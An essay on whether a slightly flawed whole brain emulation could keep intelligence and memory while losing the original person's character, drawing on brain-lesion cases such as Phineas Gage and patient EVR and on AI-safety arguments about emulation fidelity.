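# Personality change after small brain alterations, and what it suggests about the fidelity of brain emulation

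## What is a brain emulation, and what would make one faithful?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to capture its cells and the connections between them, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model, which should then behave much as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford University technical report usually called the Roadmap, set out the steps and most of the definitions that people in the field still use.

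An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original person in inner dynamics, abilities, memories and character. It could match in some of these respects and not in others. Neurologists have described patients who keep their intelligence and memories after damage to a limited part of the brain, but whose motives and conduct change so much that relatives feel they are living with someone else. A small flaw in an emulation might have the same effect, leaving a copy that still knows the original's passwords and scores well on an IQ test. It is unclear whether the comparison holds, since a brain injury and a software error are different kinds of fault.

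Character here means a person's lasting pattern of motives, self-control, concern for others and moral judgment. It is one part of personality, which also includes traits such as talkativeness and a taste for novelty. Intelligence is the ability to reason and solve problems, and memory is the store of facts, events and skills. A father might remember that he promised to collect his daughter from school and be able to work out when to leave, but not care enough to get up. Tests of memory and reasoning would not detect his problem. These categories overlap, however. Self-control, for instance, draws on planning, which many intelligence tests also measure.

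### From a brain to a running model

The Roadmap divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a dead brain, technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into sections, and image each one. Laboratories today mostly use electron microscopes on slices a few tens of nanometres thick, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

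Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software aligns them, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and sorts the cells into types. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. The software must then estimate quantities that the images do not directly show, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires, and these estimates involve much of the guesswork in building the model.

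In the last step, a computer updates the state of every modelled part from moment to moment, while a simulated body and surroundings supply sensations and receive movements. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) add a step before the scan, in which researchers record the living brain's activity. The recordings help set the model's unknown numbers, and the builders can check the finished model against them.

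Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a brain could be emulated without a theory of how the whole brain works, using a complete enough database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. The higher functions would emerge when the model ran. If they are right, a team could build a working emulation without knowing which of its parts make the person patient or honest, and would have to run it and observe how it behaves.

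### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The Roadmap defines this distinction formally. A system has an internal state *x*(*t*) that changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs, and stays within a set tolerance of the first system's states and outputs. It is an emulation only if *F* and *f* are also the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a model whose results look right only because of its output function *G*.

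Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. The same problem applies to character, since a model can reproduce how a person writes about kindness or duty without containing whatever made the person act on them.

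Stanford's planned "digital twin" would be a simulation by this distinction, despite its name. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The main instrument, functional MRI, tracks blood flow and oxygen and cannot resolve single neurons. The model may predict brain activity well, but it would not copy anyone's wiring.

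Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by features such as accurate connectivity, cell types and plasticity (the capacity of connections to change with experience). They treat faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match a biological reference, so a model can be an emulation without being a faithful one. Whether an emulation preserves personality is outside their scope.

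### What the Roadmap counts as success

Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in brain emulation, from an inventory of brain parts up to the survival of a person. Four of the levels are relevant to character.

Level 4, the species-generic emulation, shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but does not reproduce any particular person. Level 5, the individual brain emulation, has activity that resembles one particular brain's more than any other's. The Roadmap's criteria for this level include correct internal and behavioural responses and the retention of most memories and skills, but they do not mention character.

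It is disputed whether a model that reached level 5 would share the original's values, and the wording of the level does not settle the question. A strict reader could say that "correct responses" already cover values. But the comparative part of the test is loose. A woman who lost her scruples after a brain injury but kept her memories and her trade would pass it as an emulation of herself, because her brain would still resemble her own earlier brain more than anyone else's.

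Level 6a, the "social role-fit" emulation, covers a very wide range. At the low end, the emulation can do all the tasks of some ordinary human job. An accountant whose character had been badly altered might manage that for years. At the upper limit, it passes a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether the answers come from the person or the copy. This tests character far better, although the result would depend a good deal on who judges and on whether the questions ever put the copy under temptation or strain.

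An emulation meets level 6c if it is a continuation of the original person, someone whose future the original would have reason to care about as their own. A philosopher who thinks character is essential to identity would require the emulation to preserve it, though one who emphasizes memory might not. The Roadmap sets aside all the level 6 criteria because they are poorly understood and hard to turn into tests, and concentrates on levels 1 to 5.

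### How much detail, and how much error

Proposals for brain emulation leave out atomic detail in the hope that the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the particulars of its small-scale behaviour. A computer's logic operations, for example, work the same way whatever the exact currents in its circuits, so another machine can emulate it bit by bit without modelling the electronics. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a modeller has to include them all.

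No one knows where the brain falls. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. They also concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable cut-off exists. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the Roadmap, most participants put the cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that track the chemistry inside each compartment of a cell. Some thought that capturing an *individual* brain would require modelling at least the electrical properties of the cell membranes. Eighteen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

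Even a model with the right level of detail would not match the original brain thought for thought. A network of three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until two copies diverge. No brain emulation could therefore meet a strict definition of success. The Roadmap suggests a "softer" standard. Living brains develop meaningful states despite their noise, and if a model's errors are smaller than that noise, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done.

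For character, this standard is demanding but rather reassuring. People's neurons misfire all day without making them cruel, so an error that behaved like ordinary noise should leave character alone. But noise comes and goes, while a wrong setting stays wrong. A setting that shifts every synapse of one type in the same direction may not act like noise at all, even if the shift at each synapse is smaller than the noise there. Sandberg and Bostrom say only that such a standard may be possible to define. To find the tolerable error, they propose building a reference model at the highest possible resolution, then departing from it step by step until the effects become noticeable. They do not say how anyone would detect a change of character.

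### What exists now

No emulation of a human or a mouse exists on which to try that experiment. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, experts had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

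Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, but its connections were largely guessed. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the realistic number. The model simulated about five minutes of brain time, running at about 1/120 of natural speed.

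Work on flies is much further along. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The connectome appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, eleven months after HHMI Janelia first announced it in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

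The same account reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are absent in females or built differently, and about 12% show some difference in wiring. They cluster in regions that control decisions and behaviour, where they direct the same sights and smells towards different behaviour. The sensory and motor neurons are largely common to both sexes. Evolution shaped these differences, so they do not model random error, but they show that a modest change in the right place can alter an animal's behaviour without changing its senses.

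A connectome can't be run as a simulation until someone supplies the numbers it lacks. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons, built from an earlier connectome, that exchanges signals with a virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. The simulation uses a handful of them to set speed and direction or to trigger grooming and feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The simulation largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

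The brain model inside it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that its makers also scaled all the connections by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. Most of the predictions were about feeding and grooming, so wiring alone evidently determines a good deal of simple behaviour.

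The walking fly is weaker evidence. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained it to walk. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's legs, lifelike walking is little evidence that the brain model behind it is right. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly. Mineault says more bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly.

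So the fly models have no character to test. Real flies do have individual quirks, which Schons calls "personalities", but the tests so far compare the models with flies in general and cover only a small part of fly behaviour. The first fair test might come with mice, since genetically identical mice differ stably in anxiety, exploration and sociability, but a mouse emulation is some way off. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away.

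### The parts of the brain that matter most here

Until then, the evidence has to come from people whose brains have changed. Much of it concerns the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and above all their front portion, the prefrontal cortex. The lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, helps people weigh what options are worth to them and make social and moral choices. It overlaps the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. The upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex is more involved in planning and holding information in mind.

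Two other regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, form the core of the salience network, which registers what matters emotionally and socially. The anterior insula lies in a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate lies on the inner face of each hemisphere. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe near the ear, is essential for forming new memories of events. It sits several centimetres from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so a lesion, meaning a bounded area of damaged or missing tissue, can destroy much of one and leave the other whole. When one function fails and another survives, neurologists call this a dissociation. But long nerve fibres connect all these regions, and damage to the fibres can disturb a region that looks intact on a scan.

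## Would an emulation that works share the original person's values?

Much of the argument about an emulation's values comes from people who worry about AI safety. They fear that a machine more capable than humans could pursue goals that harm us, and they doubt that anyone knows how to write good goals into software from scratch. Emulation seems to avoid this problem, because an emulation would get its goals from the brain it copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman thought emulation might help people build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most kinds of thinking, but would not itself be a stable end point.

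Designed AI is now far ahead of brain emulation, so few people expect emulations to come first. Either way, it is an open question whether a working emulation would keep the original person's values.

### Why a copy might bring its motives along

The hopeful view appears in a fairly full form in Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. To build a safe AGI from scratch, programmers would have to learn how to give a machine any chosen values at all, and then spell out things like fairness and happiness in terms the machine could use. An emulation would already contain compassion and other human values, at least to the extent that the scanned person did. (A perfect copy of a cruel man would be cruel.)

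Eth expects builders to make mistakes, but thinks mistakes in an emulation would be less dangerous than mistakes in designed AI, for three reasons. The brain tolerates small disturbances. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about diagnosing antisocial tendencies, so they could screen emulations. And the brain's messy structure would probably make an emulation slow to improve itself, which would give people time to stop it. The first reason matters most here, but Eth does not say how small a disturbance has to be for the brain to tolerate it, or which functions survive. People can often walk and talk after considerable brain damage, but that doesn't show that their characters are equally robust.

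Eth sketches the expected safety of an AGI as a J-shaped curve, plotted against its similarity to a human brain. Safety falls at first because a more brainlike design is messier and so harder to align with any particular values. It rises again only when the system is similar enough to a brain to have human values of its own. AI loosely modelled on the brain is at the bottom of the curve, and Eth credits Nick Bostrom, co-author of the Roadmap, with the judgment that this kind is the least safe. The curve is not based on data. But if the shape is right, an emulation that fell short of its original would move back towards the dangerous middle, and how steeply safety declines there matters a great deal.

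A more recent online essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, offers emulation as an "existence proof" that a smarter agent can share the goals of a less smart one. If a person is scanned and the copy runs at a higher speed, both should still want to protect the same family and friends. The essay defines "weak upload sufficiency" as the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. Its only defence of this claim is the lack of a solid argument against it. It allows for exceptions, such as a copy that goes insane because it runs 10,000 times faster than everything around it, and predicts that a copy's goals would drift away from the original's over the years. But the whole discussion assumes an accurate copy, so it doesn't address how the copying itself might change someone's values.

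### The all-or-nothing argument

Around 2010 some advocates addressed the problem of inaccurate copies by arguing that emulation is nearly all-or-nothing, so a version that works at all will have roughly the motives its builders wanted.

Supporters of the view that a working emulation would probably share the original person's values contrasted emulation with designed AI. A designed program may do its job very well whatever its goals are, so a developer in a hurry can skimp on safety. The builder of an emulation can't do this as easily, because the same network of neurons produces both a person's competence and their motives, and the team copies it whole without knowing which part does what. If the copy can hold a conversation, describe its wedding and do its old job, an enormous number of settings must be about right, and it would be odd if the settings behind kindness were the exception.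 Supporters did accept that the emulation process might cause some brain damage and that developers might be tempted to tolerate it, but they thought this problem was milder than its counterpart in designed AI.

I find it easiest to see the force of this with a specific error.

 

If every neuron in an emulation had slightly wrong sodium channels, the pores that let a nerve cell fire, the error would probably cause seizures or stop activity long before it produced a competent but selfish copy. Because an error like that would affect the whole brain, competence would be good evidence that the rest of the emulation, including its motives, was accurate. Competence would be much weaker evidence about motives if the errors were concentrated in particular regions or cell types.

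Sceptics warned early on that a mistaken model of how neurons work might produce a sociopathic copy. One reply was to upload a large group, perhaps a thousand engineers, psychologists and businesspeople, so that the decent majority could restrain any who turned out badly. This would help if some of the people were badly chosen, but much less if the copying was faulty, because every copy would be made with the same mistaken neuron model.

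### Ability without caring

Other writers think that partial success is likely. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to a book by Bostrom, describes low-fidelity copies that can do some human tasks but are alien in other respects. According to *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a true human emulation would be very helpful, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to one would be quite bad. The main worry is that half-finished brain research would speed up other AI, because some of the brain's capabilities are much easier to get than a complete emulation. That reason also counts against the all-or-nothing argument.

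*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, compares ways of making people much better at solving problems. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation carries a far higher risk of distorting values than the other methods, because the structures beneath the cortex are especially important to values and would be harder to model than the cortex itself. Most of the cortex repeats a similar layered pattern, so a team that learned to model one patch would have a good start on the next. The structures beneath it include the hypothalamus, which helps to drive hunger, sex and parental care, and small clusters of cells that release dopamine and serotonin across much of the brain. These structures differ more from one another than areas of cortex do, so modelling them accurately would take much more scientific work.

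Testing could make the imbalance worse, because it is much easier to check whether an emulation can solve a puzzle than whether it gets angry at the right times. A team under pressure might therefore produce an emulation with a cortex that works well and only a rough version of the rest of the brain. That emulation might lack whatever makes humans care about each other, in which case the usual reason for trusting emulations would not apply.

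Benson-Tilsen adds that scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know little about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also needs. Where builders fill gaps by trial and error, something other than the original person will have shaped those details.

The argument is plausible but brief, and Benson-Tilsen cites no measurements for it. It also divides the brain too neatly into a cortex responsible for intelligence and deeper structures responsible for caring. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula, both parts of the cortex, are among the regions that matter most to character. Some errors in the deeper structures would also be easy to notice. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, become visibly slow and stiff as they lose dopamine cells. Benson-Tilsen's worry therefore applies best to errors too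 subtle to disturb movement or alertness, and nobody knows how common those would be.

### Two guesses about small errors

People in an online thread, *How good an emulation is required?*, guessed at what a slightly wrong emulation would be like. Some acknowledged that they were guessing, but two of the guesses are useful because they lead to different expectations.

One commenter, who reported taking only one introductory neuroscience course, thought there would be almost no middle ground between obvious failure and a faithful copy. If every interaction between neurons carried a small but significant error, the errors would compound, and the copy's thinking would look inhuman within minutes or even seconds. If the errors were smaller, negative feedback in the brain would suppress them, and nobody, including the copy itself, could tell it from the original. This adds a mechanism to the all-or-nothing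 argument. If it is correct, a capable copy with a changed character should be very rare.

Feedback keeps many things in the brain steady, but not always at the right value. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may hold a room at 25 degrees all winter when the owner set it to 20. Similarly, a model could settle into a stable pattern of activity that made it more impulsive than the original, and its feedback would then resist any return to normal. The commenter's mechanism therefore rules out errors that grow without limit, but not a lasting shift.

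Another commenter in *How good an emulation is required?* suggested that a lossy emulation might be like a human with slightly altered brain chemistry, and gave tiredness, strong emotion and alcohol as examples. A few drinks can loosen someone's restraint while leaving them able to talk, remember their address and do simple sums. An emulation permanently in that state might work well enough to satisfy its builders, but its family might be less happy with it.

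A reply in the thread objected to comparing emulation faults with the effects of drugs. Drugs mostly change the levels of the brain's own chemical signals, while the neurons keep following their usual rules. A fault in an emulation could change the rules themselves. Someone else answered that in a model built at the level of neurons or below, a fault would look exactly like a change in how neurons behave. Both could be right about different faults. Some drugs have effects close to those of a receptor that the model makes 10% too weak, but there may be no drug that acts like a mistake in the rule by which synapses strengthen over months. The effects of such a mistake might not appear until long after the first tests.

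### Would a perfect copy be mentally healthy?

In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023), Roman Krzanowski, a philosopher, and Jacob Krzanowski, a psychiatrist, argue that even a flawless emulation could become mentally ill. They reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorders, and that an emulation, by definition, replicates all the functions of the brain it copies. They conclude that an emulation will have the same propensity for mental disorders as the original brain.

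They have in mind a copy of a healthy person's brain, at the Roadmap's level 5 or above. As evidence of the propensity, they cite the fact that 21% of adults in the United States experienced mental illness in 2020. They call the argument sound if emulation is possible and the Roadmap's assumptions are true.

An emulation in the strict sense follows the same internal rules as the original, so if those rules would lead a grieving woman to become depressed, her copy should become depressed too. One could object that a tendency to break down is no more a *function* of the brain than a tendency to rust is a function of a car, so a copy might reproduce every function and leave the weakness out. But a strict emulation has to follow the same rules, including those that produce the weakness. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, and the Krzanowskis say that it may seem obvious.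 A slightly uncomfortable consequence is that a copy that could never become depressed, however bad its circumstances, would be unfaithful to the original.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski also mention flaws that builders introduce by accident, some of which might count as mental disorders. They set this possibility aside in a few sentences, although it is the more worrying one for character. A tester who met a callous or paranoid emulation would have to work out whether the original person was prone to this or the software had caused it. Psychiatric screening, one of Eth's safeguards, might not settle the question. The Krzanowskis note that diagnosis is not entirely reliable even in ordinary patients.

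### An inference from patients to emulations

None of these writers has an emulation to examine, and they mostly argue from general ideas about brains and software. Patients offer a different kind of evidence. The case for taking them as a warning has three premises:

1. Small changes to a brain can alter character while sparing intelligence and memory.
2. The errors in an emulation would resemble such changes.
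3. Neither the emulation nor its testers would readily notice.

If all three are true, a team could build a working emulation, test it, and still release it with an altered character. Any of the three could turn out to be false.

The claim about small changes would fail if careful testing showed that patients whose character changed nearly always had matching losses of reasoning or memory. It would also fail if the experience of illness explained the change in character. Someone who has lost a job, a driving licence and several friends after a stroke may become bitter because of those losses rather than the brain damage. Researchers can check for this by comparing patients who had similar illnesses but damage in different parts of the brain. If the location made no difference, the damage would probably not be the cause.

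It is harder to judge whether emulation errors would resemble brain damage. Small independent errors might average out and leave character unchanged, while large errors throughout the brain would ruin speech and memory, so the builders would notice. The inference from brain damage to emulation holds only if the errors change character without ruining those abilities. Such errors might be concentrated in certain regions or cell types, or they might affect the whole brain in a way that changes character more than reasoning.

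Lesions are a rather crude guide to errors of this kind. At the density of the cubic millimetre of human brain described earlier, a lesion of one cubic centimetre would destroy about 16 million neurons. That may look small on a scan, but a competent team would be very unlikely to leave out so many neighbouring cells. The effects of drugs, electrical stimulation and early degenerative disease may be closer to those of a wrong setting in an emulation. A good animal emulation would allow a more direct test. Its builders could degrade it step by step, as the Roadmap proposes, and see whether social behaviour changed before learning and memory did. If all three always failed together, it would be doubtful that flawed emulations resemble the patients.

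The claim that nobody would notice a change in an emulation's values could be wrong in two ways. People whose characters change may usually know it and say so, in which case an emulation might report the problem itself. Tests may also detect such changes reliably. Testers of an emulation would have advantages that no neurologist has. Benson-Tilsen lists access to all of the model's internal states, computations that repeat exactly, and side-by-side comparisons of altered versions. For example, a tester could offer the same copy the same bribe a hundred times without it remembering any of the earlier offers.

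To interpret the results, though, the tester would need to know what the original would have done with the bribe. Someone would have to collect that information before the person died, because the scan requires a dead brain. Tests of competence would not provide it. One commenter in *How good an emulation is required?* proposed letting emulations drive heavy machinery once they had passed the human tests, and then monitoring their accident rates, but an emulation that no longer loved the original's children would still do well if it drove carefully.

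Altered copies would be much less dangerous if testers could reliably catch them, though they would still be a problem for their builders. If emulation errors turned out to be nothing like brain damage, we could learn little about emulations from the patients. Emulations might still lose the original person's values, since software might go wrong in ways that no brain does.

A single well-documented patient is enough to show that character *can* change while ability survives. Claiming that a flawed emulation *probably would* change in this way requires knowing how often brain damage has this effect, how often it has no noticeable effect, and how often it harms character and ability together.

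## Can a brain lesion change character and spare intelligence?

### Phineas Gage

Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont, is the best-known patient in this literature. On 13 September 1848, when he was 25, an explosion drove an iron rod more than a metre long through his left cheek and out the top of his head. He was talking within minutes. His doctor, John Harlow, nursed him through weeks of infection and delirium, and Gage went home to his family after ten weeks.

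Most of what is known about Gage's character comes from a talk his doctor, Harlow, gave twenty years after the injury. In *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, Harlow said that Gage's employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but that after the injury he became fitful, profane, obstinate and unable to stick to a plan. They refused to take him back, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow also called him a child in his intellectual capacity and judged his intellectual faculties "decidedly impaired", although people often cite the case as a change of character with intelligence intact. Gage's memory was less affected. Harlow thought it as perfect as ever in 1848, though Gage's mother noticed a slight weakness the following year.

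Later writers embellished the story, making Gage a violent, drunken liar who drifted around fairgrounds and died penniless. In the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote a book about the case, separates the record from the inventions. Harlow mentions neither drinking nor sexual behaviour, and some of the traits in the legend belonged to patients who had radical brain surgery in the 1930s. The legend also appears in scientific journals. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, assessed 25 articles that discuss Gage and found that 13 gave him traits like those of a psychopath, while only four mentioned that he later found work and led a fairly stable life.

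Gage worked for about 18 months in a livery stable and then drove stagecoaches in Chile for about seven years. Macmillan describes the driving job in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*. An 1860 advertisement lists the run from Valparaiso to Santiago as 110 miles in 13 hours, starting at four in the morning, and the driver had to manage the horses, luggage, fares and passengers. A doctor who had lived in Valparaiso and knew Gage well reported "no impairment whatever" of his mental faculties. Macmillan suspects that the fixed routine helped Gage regain control of himself.

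The doctor had not known Gage before the accident, and his remark about mental faculties may not cover character. Nobody knows how well Gage did the job, but the man in the legend could hardly have kept it for long. Schleim also points out that things other than brain damage might have changed Gage's behaviour in 1849. He had survived a horrifying accident and a severe infection, and people may have treated him differently because of his injured face. The case is reasonable evidence that a frontal injury can alter someone's conduct for a time, but poor evidence that intelligence survives, since nobody tested Gage's.

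### Patient EVR

Psychologists tested an accountant known as EVR, whose case Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) retells it at length.

At 35, EVR was a successful accountant and comptroller. Then his personality began to change, and doctors found a large meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain, pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed the tumour, but the operation left a lesion on both sides, in the orbital cortex and the lower part of the inner surface of the frontal lobes. These areas make up most of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

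He went back to work after three months, but soon left to start a building partnership with a former colleague whom the firm had fired, and he lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him after many years of marriage, and he moved in with his parents. He remarried and divorced again. Later he considered marrying a woman 14 years older, whom he hoped to persuade to back a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home.

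He also had trouble with small things. On some days shaving and washing his hair took up all his time. He couldn't buy a minor item without studying brands and prices at length, and he refused to part with dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ, which measures non-verbal reasoning, was 108. The average for both is 100. His memory quotient was 140. His results on a standard personality questionnaire were normal, and he easily passed a card-sorting test that psychologists use to look for frontal damage. One evaluator concluded that his problems were emotional rather than neurological and that psychotherapy could treat them.

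EVR could also reason about right and wrong. An examiner described a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had once eaten human flesh to survive. EVR replied that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the illness, not to judge the act. But he had difficulty running his own life, which the tests did not require him to do.

It is debatable how much of this was a change of character. EVR's manners and temper remained appropriate. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy", which seems harsh for someone who mainly ruined himself. He still wanted a job, a wife and a business, so he arguably kept his motives and lost a practical skill, the ability to turn good judgment into action. But character includes self-control, and EVR had been prudent and responsible before, so he had lost more than a skill.

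### Which other abilities suffer

Studies of groups of patients with similar damage suggest that "intelligence spared" slightly overstates what they keep. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews several decades of this research. Patients tend to do well on conventional tests, but when researchers asked them to search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and produced fewer workable options. They also had trouble making a feasible plan to save money. Their preferences can be inconsistent: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z may still choose Z over X. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

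They also have more difficulty imagining the future, and the events they do imagine are closer to the present. Some confabulate, meaning they produce false memories without intending to deceive. Many have weaker bodily responses to emotional pictures and are worse at recognising other people's emotions.

So these patients lose some abilities that an ordinary person would call intelligent, but they often keep what IQ and memory tests measure. A lesion study of 344 patients supports this narrower claim. According to Schneider and Koenigs, poor scores on a gambling task that requires people to learn the value of different card decks were most strongly associated with ventromedial damage. Poor scores on tests of executive function, such as planning and switching between rules, were associated with damage to the upper outer prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. The separation isn't perfect,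 since damage to the upper outer region can also lower scores on the gambling task.

### Moral judgment

In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that ventromedial damage leaves moral judgment intact only for some questions, although EVR's sound answers about the psychiatrist might suggest that it does so for all. They gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage and compared their answers with other people's. Some were impersonal, such as whether to cheat on one's taxes. Others were personal and involved seriously hurting someone with one's own hands. In the most famous of these, a runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path.

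*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* recounts that in "high-conflict" personal dilemmas like this one, the patients chose the utilitarian option, the one that saves the most lives, more often than matched participants did. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of human lesion studies, reports that such patients typically answer other kinds of dilemma as healthy people do. They also decide faster in the extreme cases and show less of the skin sweating that accompanies emotion.

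Other researchers have found the same shift in patients beyond the original six, including others with ventromedial damage, people with frontal head injuries and people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten such studies and suggests that the patients feel less distress at the thought of harming someone.

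Its meaning is less certain. If these patients simply felt less, they should be cool and calculating in other situations too, but they are not. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes their behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers more often than other people, although accepting would have left them better off. The game used real money, whereas in the dilemmas patients only said what someone ought to do, so nobody knows whether they would really push the man.

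The researchers also compared patients' answers with other people's, not with the patients' own earlier answers, so they could not show that any particular patient had changed. The utilitarian answer is not obviously worse either, since many philosophers defend it. A better sign of impairment is that the patients tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they judge failed attempts to harm someone, and accidental harm, differently from most people.

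Damage to a brain region important for memory can also alter moral judgment. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to both hippocampi. These patients approved of the utilitarian option *less* often than healthy participants and showed more emotional arousal. Moral judgment seems to depend on several regions that can influence it in different directions.

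### Damage in infancy

EVR had learned how to behave before his tumour appeared. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Loring and Meador summarise both patients' histories.

The first was a woman of 20. A vehicle had run over her when she was 15 months old, and she had seemed to recover within days. At three she did not respond normally to punishment. As a teenager she was abusive and stole from her family and from shops. She had a baby at 18 and showed no sensitivity to its needs. The second was a man of 23. Surgeons had removed a right frontal tumour when he was three months old. He lacked motivation, lied often for no apparent reason, stole, and sometimes assaulted people. He too neglected his child.

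Neither patient could give the sensible answers that EVR gave to questions about social situations, presumably because they had never acquired the knowledge. They also behaved worse than adults with comparable lesions. Two patients can't establish a rule, especially as only the woman had damage on both sides, but the contrast with EVR makes sense, because an adult can keep moral knowledge and lose the use of it, while a child may never learn it.

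*Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a well-mannered boy of nine, an excellent student, who put an iron bar into the machinery of a sawmill. The bar spun back and broke his skull. He became distractible, disobedient and quarrelsome, and his behavior worsened as he grew older. At 40 he had a job in the civil service, but he had attacked friends over trivial matters and punched his adolescent son in front of the son's friends.

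For brain emulation the adult patients are the closer comparison, because the person whose brain was scanned would already have grown up.

### A tumour that came back

Doctors see the change from most lesions only once and cannot undo it. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described an exception in *Right Orbitofrontal Tumor With Pedophilia Symptom and Constructional Apraxia Sign* (2003). A 40-year-old schoolteacher began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He knew this was wrong, but his urges overrode his restraint. A court sent him to a treatment programme, which expelled him because he kept propositioning people there.

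He then went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumour in the right orbitofrontal region. After surgeons removed it, the urges disappeared. He completed a treatment programme and returned home. Some months later the headaches came back, and he secretly began to collect pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and a second operation ended the behaviour.

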